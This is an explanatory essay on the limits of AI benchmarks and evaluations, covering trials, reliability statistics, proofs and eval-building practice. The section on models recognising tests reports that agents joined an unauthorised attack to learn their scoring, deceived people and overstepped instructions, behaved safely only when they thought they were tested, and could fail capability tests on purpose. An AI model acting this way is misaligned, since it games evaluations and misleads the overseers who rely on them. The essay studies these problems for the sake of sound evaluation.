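Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested this in a randomised trial with 1,298 UK adults. Participants read medical scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain, as if they were the patient. They chose one of five responses, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had in mind. Three doctors had agreed on the right response to each of the ten scenarios, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

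Three groups used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they normally would, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right response 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right response less than 44.2% of the time. They were no better than the control group at choosing a response, and significantly worse at naming a condition.

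The transcripts show where the models' knowledge got lost:

| Stage | Share that included a relevant condition |
|---|---|
| Model alone, given the full scenario | 91–99% |
| Model in conversation with a participant | 66–73% |
| Participant's final answer | under 35% |

Some of the loss occurred before the model could help. The researchers read 30 conversations closely, and in 16 of them the participant's opening message left out important information. Only seven of those 16 participants supplied more later. The larger loss came after the model had replied. At most about half of the participants whose chatbot mentioned a relevant condition went on to name one. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were right. In participants' final answers, 39% of the conditions were right, so people were hardly better than chance at picking out the correct suggestions.

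Poor communication explains less of the participants' failure to choose the right response. The models alone chose the wrong response 44% of the time, so even participants who described everything and followed the advice perfectly would often have chosen wrongly.

Bean and colleagues tested the models on 236 medical exam questions from MedQA about the same conditions. The scores were largely unrelated to how well participants did with the same model and scenario. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions, but participants using it succeeded less than 20% of the time. Simulating the participants with language models didn't predict their results much better. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and their results on this measure had no relationship to those of real people.

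Tests of agents also commonly use simulated users. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) describes an experiment by Seshadri and colleagues on tau-bench, which simulates customer service. Changing the model that played the customer moved agents' success rates by up to 9 points. Agents scored lower with simulated customers than with real people on hard tasks, and higher on moderately difficult ones.

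The medical trial is limited in that its participants were not ill and its models date from 2024. Newer models may be better at asking for missing symptoms or at making the most urgent possibility clear. A higher MedQA score would not show such an improvement, because the exam questions already contain the relevant symptoms.

### When two good studies don't add up

In the trial, people often didn't learn the condition that the model could identify. A hospital's plan to use the model could therefore still fail even if the model identifies the right condition and people who know their condition make better decisions. Reynolds's method for finding such gaps is to record what each study tested, on which cases, under what conditions, with what outcome and in what period. If the end of one study doesn't match the start of the next on all five points, the argument needs further support to connect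 them.

In one example, a model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when given the relevant text, and in a separate study, lawyers catch 99% of the invented citations in memos from a research tool. These results don't establish that the reviewed memos are reliable, because the benchmark didn't test searching and the lawyers checked only the citations in the memos. If the tool fails to find an important case for 20% of requests, a fifth of the memos are defective even though both results are accurate.

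Two studies can also match on every point and still give a wrong answer together. The calculation that a firm needs is

chance of a defective memo = chance of a defective draft × chance that review misses the defect

and the chance that review misses a defect may depend on the system that wrote the draft. As an invented example, say a high-scoring system produces 10 defective drafts per 100 and a low-scoring one produces 40. The better system's errors are mostly missing cases, and reviewers catch half of them. The weaker system invents citations, and reviewers catch them all. Over both systems, reviewers catch 45 of 50 defects, or 90%. Applying that average predicts one defective memo per 100 from the better system and four from the weaker one. The actual numbers are five and zero, so the system with the better drafts produces the worse memos.

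Caban proposes a rule of thumb for agent benchmarks that multiplies the validity of the tasks, the simulated users and the grader. If they retain 70%, 80% and 75% of the "valid signal", the benchmark retains at most 42%. The formula is a useful reminder that small problems accumulate, but it should be treated with caution because errors at different stages can reinforce or cancel each other, and a single percentage doesn't show which is happening.

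Reynolds's main example is an imaginary employment-law group in Ontario that wants a tool to draft research memos. The tool's developer reports a high score for legal reasoning. The group would use the tool for two kinds of request: whether a dismissal clause is enforceable, and how much notice an employee is owed. It takes 200 past requests of each kind. Before anyone sees the tool's drafts, two lawyers list the authorities that each memo must cite. Other lawyers then review the drafts as they would at work. The group also repeats the test with irrelevant cases planted near the top of the search results.

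The firm requires 95% confidence that the defect rate after review is below 3%, and it will not accept any citation that can't be traced to a source. Reynolds made up the following results to show how one trial can support different conclusions.

| Request and search results | Defective drafts | Defective after review | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissal clause, ordinary | 38 of 200 | 1 of 200 | Supported |
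| Dismissal clause, irrelevant cases added | 46 of 200 | 2 of 200 | Unresolved |
| Notice period, ordinary | 52 of 200 | 18 of 200 | Refuted |
| Notice period, irrelevant cases added | 61 of 200 | 24 of 200 | Refuted |

Two defects in 200 is 1%, but the true rate could be as high as 3.1%, slightly above the firm's limit. The share of defects that review removes also varies widely. With ordinary search results, review removes 37 of 38 defects from the memos on dismissal clauses but only 34 of 52 from those on notice periods.

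None of these conclusions depend on the developer's score, because the trial replaces the benchmark as evidence about this use. The trial doesn't confirm that the benchmark predicts anything, since it tested only one system, with one score. To test the benchmark, the firm would have to run several systems on the same requests and see whether those with higher scores produced fewer defects. The trial also doesn't show how the system would perform after an update to the model or the legal database.

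### Benchmarks of paid work

Few buyers can afford a trial like that for every product. Some benchmark makers have instead tried to make their tests more like paid work. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed three such benchmarks for Epoch AI.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Average time for a person | Best result, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | 240 freelance projects, mostly design and media | 29 hours | 4% |
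| APEX-Agents | 480 tasks from banking, consulting and corporate law | 2 hours | 30% |
| GDPval | 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations | 7 hours | 74% |

All three benchmarks represent economically valuable work, but the best result was 4% on one and 74% on another. Although these scores are ten months old, the gap between them still shows why a claim that AI can do a certain share of such work means little unless we know which work it covers.

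The percentages don't measure quite the same thing either. For GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, experts judge whether the AI's output is at least as good as a professional's, while for APEX-Agents a model checks the output against a list of facts. The APEX-Agents tasks were also revised to be harder for models, so they may not represent ordinary work. Poor harnesses may have lowered some scores. For example, one harness used for the Remote Labor Index could not run popular design programs such as Photoshop.

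The tasks also differ from real work in other ways. The system gets one set of instructions and delivers one result, with no chance to ask what the client wants or respond to feedback. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index supply only the files each task needs. APEX-Agents adds unrelated and duplicate files, but none of the three places a task within a company's wider policies and plans. Brand and Burnham conclude that even near-perfect scores would not mean AI could take over whole jobs. They expect workers to spend less time carrying out tasks and more time planning, delegating and checking. They also expect progress on these benchmarks to go along with real usefulness. This is plausible, but their review doesn't measure usefulness.

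### Evidence that progress carries over

Benchmark scores are stronger evidence that one model is better than another than of how good either model is. In METR's study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did much better on the tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and maintainers would also have merged far more of its patches. The test results made both models look better than they were but ranked them correctly.

The best evidence from people at work is a randomised trial with more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, gave each of them one of 13 language models or no AI, and had experienced professionals grade the results. People with AI worked faster, and their work averaged 3.9 out of 7, compared with 3.3 for people without AI. Each additional year of model progress cut the time per task by about 8%.

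That trend is barely statistically significant. Merali's analysis also assigns the group without AI the date of ChatGPT's launch, November 2022, so some of the 8% may reflect the difference between having a model and having none. The gains were much smaller on tasks with many steps and outside tools, although participants had only a basic chat window with limited tools.

However, more computing power in training improved the quality only of work that models did alone, not of work that people did with them. Merali suggests that people stop once the work seems good enough. Money alone can't explain why they would stop, since a grade of 5 doubled a participant's pay and the average grade was well below that. As in the medical trial, better output from the model did not lead to better work from the person using it, so a benchmark that tests models alone could show steady progress in quality that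 doesn't appear in such users' work.

Merali compared models by release date and training compute, not by benchmark scores. Combining this study with Zhu's does not establish that higher scores save time, even though release date accounts for about half of the variation in the general factor that Zhu found behind benchmark scores. Reynolds warns against combining findings in this way. The two studies used different models, and release date also reflects changes that benchmarks may not capture, such as clearer writing.

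*Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models from Natural Language Processing* (Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues, 2025) compared benchmark scores with human preferences more directly. More than 2,000 people compared answers from Meta's Llama 2 chat models with answers from GPT-3.5, and their preferences correlated strongly with scores on most of 160 benchmarks. But the study covered only four models, which differed mainly in size, so it supports choosing the larger model in a family but is little help in choosing between close rivals from different companies. Models that scored higher on most benchmarks, however, received worse ratings for safety.

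A stricter check is whether a benchmark predicts anything beyond general ability. Gevers and Daelemans (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, ran 23 models on four benchmarks of common sense and on eight tasks that require it, such as working out what someone falsely believes or recognising an indirect request. Once model size and results on unrelated tests were accounted for, the benchmarks consistently improved predictions for only a few of the eight tasks. Versions with cleaned-up or reworded questions predicted no better than the originals. The eight tasks are also small tests, so performance in real use is presumably even harder to predict.

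A buyer can reasonably expect a model with a much higher average score to be more useful, especially for saving time on self-contained tasks. But none of these studies shows how to convert a five-point lead into hours saved or errors avoided.

### Models that recognise a test

A system may behave differently in tests and in real use if it can tell them apart. The agents that joined an unauthorised attack during an OpenAI evaluation, most often to learn how the test scored them, evidently knew they were being tested, and in ordinary work there would have been no score for them to look for.

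Whether a model recognises a test affects its safety scores more than most of its ability scores. Recognising a test doesn't help a model solve a mathematics problem that is too hard for it. But nearly any model can refuse a harmful request or leave a forbidden file alone, so a safety test measures whether it does, and that can depend on whether it classifies the situation as a test.

Suppose a model behaves safely 99% of the time when it thinks it is in a test and 90% of the time otherwise. It recognises 80% of test items, and mistakes 10% of real requests for tests. Its safety score will be

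0.8 × 99% + 0.2 × 90% = 97.2%

but in real use it will behave safely only

0.1 × 99% + 0.9 × 90% = 90.9%

of the time. Its failure rate is more than three times as high as the test suggests. A second model that behaves safely 95% of the time everywhere would get a lower score and be safer to use. Tests for dangerous abilities have the reverse problem, since a low score is the reassuring one and a model that recognises the test could fail on purpose.

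This can happen without any intent to deceive. A model might treat an implausible scenario as fiction and play along, which could make it look more dangerous than it is. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which summarises an assessment of the strongest models inside four AI companies, describes agents that routinely deceived people or overstepped their instructions to complete hard tasks. But METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent did something egregious to gain long-term power.

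Questionnaires about attitudes may be an even worse guide to behaviour. Reynolds cites an experiment by Jung and colleagues (2026), who gave language models psychological tests designed for people and then observed the models on related tasks. Ranking the models by test score did not match ranking them by behaviour, and for sexism and racism the two rankings ran in opposite directions. This could happen because models recognise a questionnaire and give the approved answer, or because the questionnaire measures the wrong thing.

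METR's assessment used six benchmarks to help judge what agents could do. To judge how agents tend to behave, it gave little weight to benchmarks and drew instead on incidents that companies had reported, publicly or privately, and on cheating in its own tests. Incidents from real use avoid the problem of agents recognising that they are being tested. But they can't replace a safety score, because they show that a kind of behaviour occurs without showing how often, and they leave out whatever nobody noticed or reported.

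## What test results can show about general correctness

A single incident can show that a system sometimes misbehaves, but no number of uneventful runs can show that it never will. Claims that a system is correct have the same asymmetry if they cover everything the system might do. People also use "correct" for two much smaller claims. Suppose an AI system writes a program to identify leap years. "Correct" could mean any of these:

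- One answer is right: the program classifies 2024 as a leap year.
- One output passes its tests: the program gives the right results for 2000, 2023 and 2024.
- A system meets its specification on every permitted input: the program is right about every year.

A leap-year program that only checks whether the year is divisible by 4 passes all three tests but gets 1900 wrong. Even a perfect leap-year program wouldn't show that the AI system that wrote it is generally correct, because general correctness also covers every other task that users may give the system.

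The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra famously argued in *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970) that testing can show that a program has bugs, but never that it has none. A single failure disproves the claim that a program is correct for every input, while a pass confirms it only for the input tested. Dijkstra calculated that a computer of the time would need about 30,000 years to perform each of its possible multiplications once, so nobody could check them all.

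The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out an exception. If a program has a finite set of inputs, testing all of them proves it correct. Someone who only needs the years from 1 to 9999 can run the leap-year program on every one. Testing every input is infeasible for a language model. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10⁸⁰ possible sequences of 20 words. The model's output can also vary between runs, so it might later fail on an input it has already passed.

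### How many failures a perfect score allows

Testing can still put a limit on how often a system fails. Suppose a system fails on a share p of the inputs it meets in use. It passes one randomly chosen test with probability 1 − p, and it passes n independent tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is reasonably compatible with a perfect score, set this probability to 5%:

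(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If a system passes every test, the upper limit on its failure rate, at 95% confidence, is about three divided by the number of tests. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 500 tests without a failure, the limit is 0.6%. A system with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5% chance of a perfect score, so an evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 0.6%. But a system that fails 0.6% of the time fails about 6,000 times in a million uses. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but 500 tests aren't enough to show that. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take about three million tests without a failure.

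Safety benchmarks can rule out common failures much more easily than rare ones. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives figures for AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests. A model that gives a harmful answer 1% of the time would have only a 0.5% chance of completing the set without one, so a clean result is strong evidence against a rate that high. The chance rises to 59% at a rate of 0.1%, and to 95% at 0.01%.

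A test result that includes a failure can still be evidence that a model is fairly safe. Kaur compares two harm rates for a model given 520 requests. At a rate of 1%, it would give about five harmful answers, and at 0.5%, two or three. Getting exactly one harmful answer is about seven times as likely at the lower rate. That result therefore supports the claim that the model gives harmful answers less than 1% of the time, although it disproves the claim that it never does.

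The rule of three also treats all failures alike. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) notes that most failures of AI agents are benign, but some are catastrophic. An upper limit of 0.6% on the failure rate might be acceptable if the failures are badly formatted replies, but not if they are deleted databases.

### When the limit does not hold

The rule assumes that failures are independent. If the 500 tests come in groups of 25 similar prompts, and results within each group have a correlation of 0.1, they provide about as much information as 147 independent tests, and the limit rises to about 2%. Repeating the same prompts adds little, because a few prompts can cause most of the failures. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports an experiment that ran each prompt three times on several models. The average failure rate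 was 14.4%, but 81.7% of the combinations of prompt and model had no failures, while several prompts failed every time.

The grader also has to notice failures. If it catches only a share s of them, the limit becomes 3/(n × s). With a judge that catches one failure in five, a perfect score on 500 tests shows only that the failure rate is below 3%. Evaluators often give readers little help in estimating s. Caban surveyed 55 papers on evaluating agents and found that 26 reported no chance-corrected measure of agreement between graders.

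Finally, the tests have to resemble the inputs the system will receive in use. Kaur compared the prompts in two safety benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found the benchmark prompts were over three times as similar to one another as to the queries. Unless there is some reason to think the system fails at similar rates on both kinds of input, a clean result on the benchmark puts no upper limit on its failure rate in use.

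This assumption fails when an adversary chooses the inputs. A low failure rate on random inputs shows that bad inputs are rare, but an attacker needs only one. If a system fails on one input in a million, random testing will probably miss that input, while an attacker who finds it can submit it every time and make every request fail.

Evaluators can test for this by hiring skilled attackers, but an expert who sends 100 prompts, adapting each to the last reply, has run one trial, not 100. One trial can still be very informative. In Kaur's hypothetical example, a campaign of attacks succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. A failed campaign is then as strong evidence that a model is acceptable as a clean result on about 4,400 fixed prompts would be that its harm rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1%. To estimate the 90% figure, evaluators have to try the same procedure on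 a model they know to be unsafe. According to Kaur, AI laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often the procedure succeeds against them. Even with that figure, the result is weak evidence about attackers who are more skilled than the testers.

### The argument from aircraft software

Engineers faced the problem of rare failures long before language models existed. Some aircraft systems must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated that a system just meeting this target would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would still wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

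Butler and Finelli considered two ways around this. One is to keep fixing bugs and extrapolate from the falling failure rate. In one experiment, a program failed on 98% of inputs after the first fix and on 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

Another way to seek high reliability with less testing is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the output that at least two versions agree on. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together about three times in a trillion runs. But independence is hard to justify, since different programmers can make the same mistake. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of a program ran on a million inputs, and they failed together far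 more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Showing that very reliable versions fail independently would take as much testing as the method was supposed to save. Anyone who relies on several language models to check one another faces the same difficulty.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They accepted that combining tests with other evidence, such as good engineering practice, could support stronger claims. But they thought that for some real systems, even the combined evidence would fall short by several orders of magnitude.

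The argument also applies to less extreme targets. Strigini (2021) cites a calculation by the research organisation RAND that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they cause no more than about one death per 100 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

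### Replies to the argument

Computers are now fast enough to simulate enormous numbers of tests. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), reviewing their argument 20 years later in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, agreed that this helps, but wrote that once tests are easy to run, the main doubt becomes whether the harness and the grader are trustworthy. If there is a 1% chance that the grader cannot detect some kind of failure, running another billion tests with it does not reduce that chance.

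Butler and Finelli also acknowledged an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly in use but can be tested quickly. If a system receives one input per day and a test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls from 1.14 million years to 1.3 years. Ashmore's *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014) argues that quantifying reliability is possible in at least one meaningful case, though unlikely to be practical in every case. Littlewood and Strigini objected to a universal limit because the evidence available for a simple nuclear shutdown system is very different from the evidence for a network that controls air traffic, although others often credit them with proposing such a limit.

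Another reply is to start with a small release. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (2021) gives a mathematical account of releasing self-driving cars gradually. The developer first needs to be confident only that an accident is unlikely during a short, limited trial, and each period without an accident then justifies a larger trial. This makes the early decisions easier to justify, but the public still bears some risk while the evidence accumulates.

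Researchers have also tried to estimate the rates of rare language model failures from fewer tests. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates how likely each test query is to produce a given behaviour, then extrapolates to the far larger number of queries a model will receive in use. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) addresses the problem that 2,000 runs per model typically show no failures, which by the rule of three only puts the rate below 0.15%. The researchers partly reverse the training that made a failure rare, count failures once they are common, and use those counts to estimate the rate in the original model.

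Both methods assume that a pattern continues beyond the data, as Butler and Finelli's first shortcut did, though not nearly as far. They also estimate the rate of a failure that somebody has already defined. In ALE's example, a program looks for one type of comparison in the model's code, so the estimate doesn't cover other mistakes. The forecasting study doesn't cover changes in the kinds of queries users send. These methods are a good way to learn how rare a known failure is, but they can't show that a system has no unknown ones.

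Some engineers object to putting probabilities on design faults, since a program either has a given fault or doesn't. Littlewood and Strigini reply that the uncertainty is still real, and that people who disagree about how to certify software are disagreeing about which method would lead to fewer accidents. They add that some evidence, such as a proof, bears on whether a program has any faults at all. The probability that it has none, which they call its "probability of perfection", can be high even if nobody could run enough tests to establish a very low failure rate.

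### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

AI agents usually have a more ordinary problem than one failure in a billion, which is that they often succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. Two measures describe this from opposite sides. Pass@k is the chance of at least one success in k attempts at an item, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If an agent has a chance p of passing an item on each independent attempt,

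pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

pass^k = pᵏ

An agent that succeeds on 75% of attempts has a 98% chance of at least one success in three attempts and a 42% chance of three successes. The second figure matters more to a company whose agent handles refunds unattended, because customers whose requests fail don't benefit from the agent's success with others.

These figures apply to a single item, or to a benchmark on which every item has the same 75% chance. An average score of 75% can also arise in other ways.

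| How the 75% average arises | At least one success in three | Three successes in three |
|---|---|---|
| Every item has a 75% chance | 98% | 42% |
| Half the items always pass, half have a 50% chance | 94% | 56% |
| Three-quarters of items always pass, the rest never do | 75% | 75% |

The last agent may be the easiest to work with, since its owner can find out which tasks it fails and give those to someone else. The average score doesn't show this difference, but running each item several times does.

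Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University (2026) studied how reliable agents are in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each agent attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, and 26 customer service tasks from tau-bench five times each. The researchers had excluded another 24 tau-bench tasks because of known errors. They also reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail on purpose. An earlier version of the paper covered 14 models and miscalculated consistency, an error the team has since corrected.

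They measured consistency with a formula that gives a task 1 if the agent always passes or always fails it, and 0 if it passes half the time:

consistency = (2 × share of attempts passed − 1)²

An agent that approves the same refund request in three of five attempts scores only 0.04 for consistency on that task. The formula is designed to measure consistency separately from success, so an agent that fails every task on every attempt scores a perfect 1.

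Consistency was low across all the models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most agents handled tool failures and changes in data format well, but many did worse when the researchers reworded a request without changing its meaning. Newer models were better at estimating their overall chance of success, but they were not reliably better at identifying which tasks they had failed, and on GAIA some recent models were worse at this. Newer models also broke fewer rules in the customer service tasks, where the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

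Rabanser and colleagues combined consistency, robustness and predictability into one reliability score and found that it improved only slightly over 24 months, while accuracy rose much more. The reliability gains were moderate on tau-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Comparing these trends provides weaker evidence than the results for each measure, because a ten-point rise in accuracy and a ten-point rise in a composite score don't represent the same amount of progress. The study also used only two benchmarks, with one harness for each, and a language model judged the rule violations.

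Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that a model with 100% accuracy is perfectly consistent, but point out that agents are far from that on realistic tasks, so improvements in accuracy can't yet be relied on to make them consistent. High accuracy still helps. If an agent passes 98% of attempts on average, the average chance of five successes in a row is at least 90%, however the failures are distributed. But the same calculation gives no guarantee for 50 attempts, and an agent in regular use may make thousands.

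How much consistency an agent needs depends on who checks its work. The Princeton team's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) suggests that an agent with 90% accuracy may be good enough to assist a person but not to work alone. This assumes that the person can recognise the agent's mistakes, and participants in the medical trial often couldn't tell when a chatbot's suggestions were wrong.

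### What a machine-checked proof adds

A proof can establish what no amount of testing can, because it covers all permitted inputs at once. To prove the leap-year program correct, someone would show from its code that it follows the calendar's rules for every year. In a machine-checked proof, a program such as Lean checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules of logic. Readers then need to trust only the checker and the statement being proved, not the person or AI system that wrote the proof.

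A proof of correctness shows that a program meets its specification, but the specification can be wrong. Suppose a developer specifies that a sorting program must return a list in which no number is smaller than the one before it. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, because the developer forgot to require that the output contain the same numbers as the input. A flawless proof would therefore show that this useless program is "correct". A proof also normally covers a mathematical description of the program, so faults in the hardware or in the software that runs it can still cause failures. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody was collecting evidence on how often "proved" properties turned out to be false.

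In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-written refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, describes its machine-checked Lean proof. The hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true-or-false values satisfies a list of simple conditions. It held that the time needed to solve the hardest cases must grow exponentially with the number of values. No benchmark could have established the refutation, because it covers 3-SAT problems of every size and a benchmark tests only finitely many inputs.

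The Lean proof establishes the theorem, but it doesn't show that the system that wrote it is generally correct. The proof would be just as valid if the system had first produced a thousand wrong ones, because the checker would have rejected them. With a sound checker, a low pass rate means spending more time and money but doesn't let errors through, so pass@k is the relevant measure. The system could still be wrong about the next theorem, or give bad advice about a contract, where there may be nothing to catch the mistake.

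A developer can build a more trustworthy system out of an unreliable model by using software that releases only the proofs Lean accepts. If Lean and the software around it work properly, the system never releases an invalid proof, whatever the input. This guarantee is narrow, because the system may find no proof or prove a statement that differs from the one the user had in mind.

### Tasks without a specification

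Many tasks, such as writing a condolence letter or advising someone on a career, have no specification that would settle whether an output is right. Butler and Finelli wrote that software is correct or incorrect only with respect to its specification. Without one, the claim that a system is generally correct has no definite meaning, so neither a test nor a proof can support it. For the same reason, general correctness is largely the wrong standard for these tasks, and it is largely unfair to fault a system for not meeting it.

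Even when no one can write down what makes a system's output good, a test can measure how often a particular group of readers accepts it, as METR did with software maintainers. The result depends on who the readers are, but it is still useful. For example, a buyer learns something from knowing that a certain group of editors accepted 90% of the letters a system wrote.

Open-ended tasks also often have parts that people can specify. Nobody can define the ideal conversation with an airline's customer, but the airline can require its agent to verify the customer's identity, refund the right amount and make no unauthorised changes to a booking. Rabanser and colleagues checked rules like these by reading the full records of conversations, not just the final results. Developers can prove that some rules always hold, which is better than testing them. For example, if the payment software blocks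 any refund larger than the original fare, they can prove that the limit holds in every conversation without knowing how the model works. The tone of the agent's apology will still be a matter of judgement.

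## Testing whether a change improves a targeted behaviour

Developers usually change an AI system to improve a particular behaviour rather than to make it correct in general. In the earlier example, a developer rewrites an agent's instructions to stop it saving files in the wrong folder. The claim to test is that the new instructions made the agent choose the right folder more often on similar tasks.

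To test whether a change improves a targeted behaviour, the developer runs the old and new versions on the same cases, with the same harness and grader, and counts the cases whose results changed. Because the two versions differ in only one respect, this paired comparison requires fewer assumptions than a comparison of rival products.

### Which errors cancel out

As in any paired comparison, the effect of unusually hard cases largely cancels out. The effect of the harness does too, because a harness that suits a company's models suits the old and new versions of its agent about equally.

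Grading errors cancel only in part. The earlier formula for the observed score implies that

observed gain = (share of right outputs accepted − share of wrong outputs accepted) × true gain

The grader in that example, which accepts 90% of right outputs and 20% of wrong ones, would measure a true gain of 6 points as (0.9 − 0.2) × 6 = 4.2 points if the change doesn't affect either rate. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, argues on similar grounds that a judge model can be less capable than the model it judges, because it only has to treat both versions of that model alike.

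Other problems don't cancel:

- The grader may have a blind spot. If a judge never notices invented citations, a change that doubles their number leaves the score where it was.
- The change may affect how the grader treats the outputs. If new instructions make answers longer and the judge prefers long answers, the score can rise without any improvement.
- The system may recognise the test, so that the change alters its behaviour there but not in real use.
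- Something else may have changed between the two runs. Kaplan got results that differed by up to about 3 points for the same unmodified model on different servers.
- The cases may not represent the requests that users make.
- The change may damage behaviour that none of the cases test.

### Building the test

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (January 2026) and hamel.dev's *AI Evals* describe how developers can build such a test ("evals" is short for evaluations). Hamel Husain and Shreya Shankar, who wrote *AI Evals*, have taught the subject to more than 5,000 engineers and product managers. Both guides are based on experience rather than controlled experiments, and they agree on most points.

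The developer first has to define the behaviour precisely enough to grade. "Saves files in the right place" is too vague. A better definition is that when a request names a folder, every file the user asked for ends up in that folder and nothing in other folders changes. Anthropic recommends cases on which two experts would independently reach the same verdict. The guide on hamel.dev warns against writing detailed criteria before looking at real examples, because people often change their minds about what counts as good once they start reading. The developer can instead draft a definition, revise it after reading some examples, and settle on it before the comparison begins. Revising it after that would make it too easy to pick the definition under which the change succeeded.

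Test cases should come from real failures where possible. Anthropic suggests starting with 20 to 50, taken from bug reports, support requests and checks that developers already do by hand. Husain and Shankar suggest reading about 100 varied records of real sessions and noting whatever seems wrong. They advise reading the first 30 without a model's help, since its suggestions can bias the reader.

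Some cases should also test for overcorrection. When Anthropic worked on web search in its Claude app, it tested questions that call for a search, such as the weather, and questions that don't, such as who founded Apple. If it had included only the first kind, a model that searched for everything would have got a perfect score. The folder test also needs requests that don't name a folder, to check whether the new instructions make the agent invent one.

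When developers test a change on cases chosen because the agent failed them, the score can rise even if the change has no effect, because some of those failures were due to chance. Suppose the agent failed 40 cases but has a 50% chance of passing each one on any given run. If the developer runs the unchanged agent again, it will pass about 20 of them. Comparing the new version's results with the original failures would wrongly credit the change with those 20 passes. The developer therefore has to rerun the old version on the same cases and compare the new version with that rerun.

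A program that grades outputs, for example by checking which folder a file is in, needs testing too. It should pass a reference solution and fail a few outputs known to be wrong. Anthropic also recommends reading the records of failed attempts to see whether the failures were fair. Its model Claude Opus 4.5 initially scored 42% on the CORE-Bench benchmark, partly because the grader rejected 96.12 when the expected answer was 96.124991. After researchers fixed several such faults and used a less restrictive harness, the score rose to 95%.

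If the grader is a model, the guide on hamel.dev recommends having an expert label 100 to 200 examples of each kind of failure. A small share of these can go into the grader's prompt. The developer uses about half of the rest to refine the prompt and keeps the other half for a single final check of how well the grader agrees with the expert.

Each run should start from a clean copy of the environment. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the project history from earlier attempts. If the old version runs first, the new one could benefit from its work in the same way. Running both versions at the same time, on the same machines, also reduces the risk that a difference between servers will be mistaken for an effect of the change.

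Repeated runs show how much results vary when nothing has changed. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, ran the same model twice on about 25,000 questions at temperature 0, and 1.3% of the results changed from right to wrong or the reverse. Changing only the hardware or the software that runs the model raised this share to as much as 2.8%.

Replaying part of a failed run can sometimes remove this variation. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) describes a tool that records what an agent received from its model and tools. A developer can then feed the recorded replies back to the agent while running new code for the part under test. In trials on six recorded failures, the tests failed on the faulty code and passed on both repaired code and harmless changes. These trials used simulated model replies, however. The method also suits changes to the software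 around a model better than changes to the model's instructions, because testing new instructions requires running the model live.

Finally, the developer should hold some cases back until the change is finished. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) describes two prompts that both scored 16 out of 24 on the development cases but differed by 8.34 points on 120 held-out cases. In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026), a prompt tuned on 24 tasks raised the average score on 500 new tasks from 0.702 to 0.781, a smaller gain than on the original 24.

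Held-out cases don't help if they have the same flaw as the other cases. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) found that a quirk in the answer options of one maths benchmark appeared in the development, selection and final test cases. An agent could score higher on all three sets by exploiting the quirk, without getting better at mathematics.

### Keeping solved cases

Once the agent reliably passes a case, the case can become a regression test. Anthropic distinguishes capability suites, which contain tasks that a system still struggles with, from regression suites, which it should pass almost entirely. Husain and Shankar warn that if a system passes all its tests, the tests are probably too easy. This is good advice for a capability suite, but a regression suite is still useful at 100% because it can show when something breaks.

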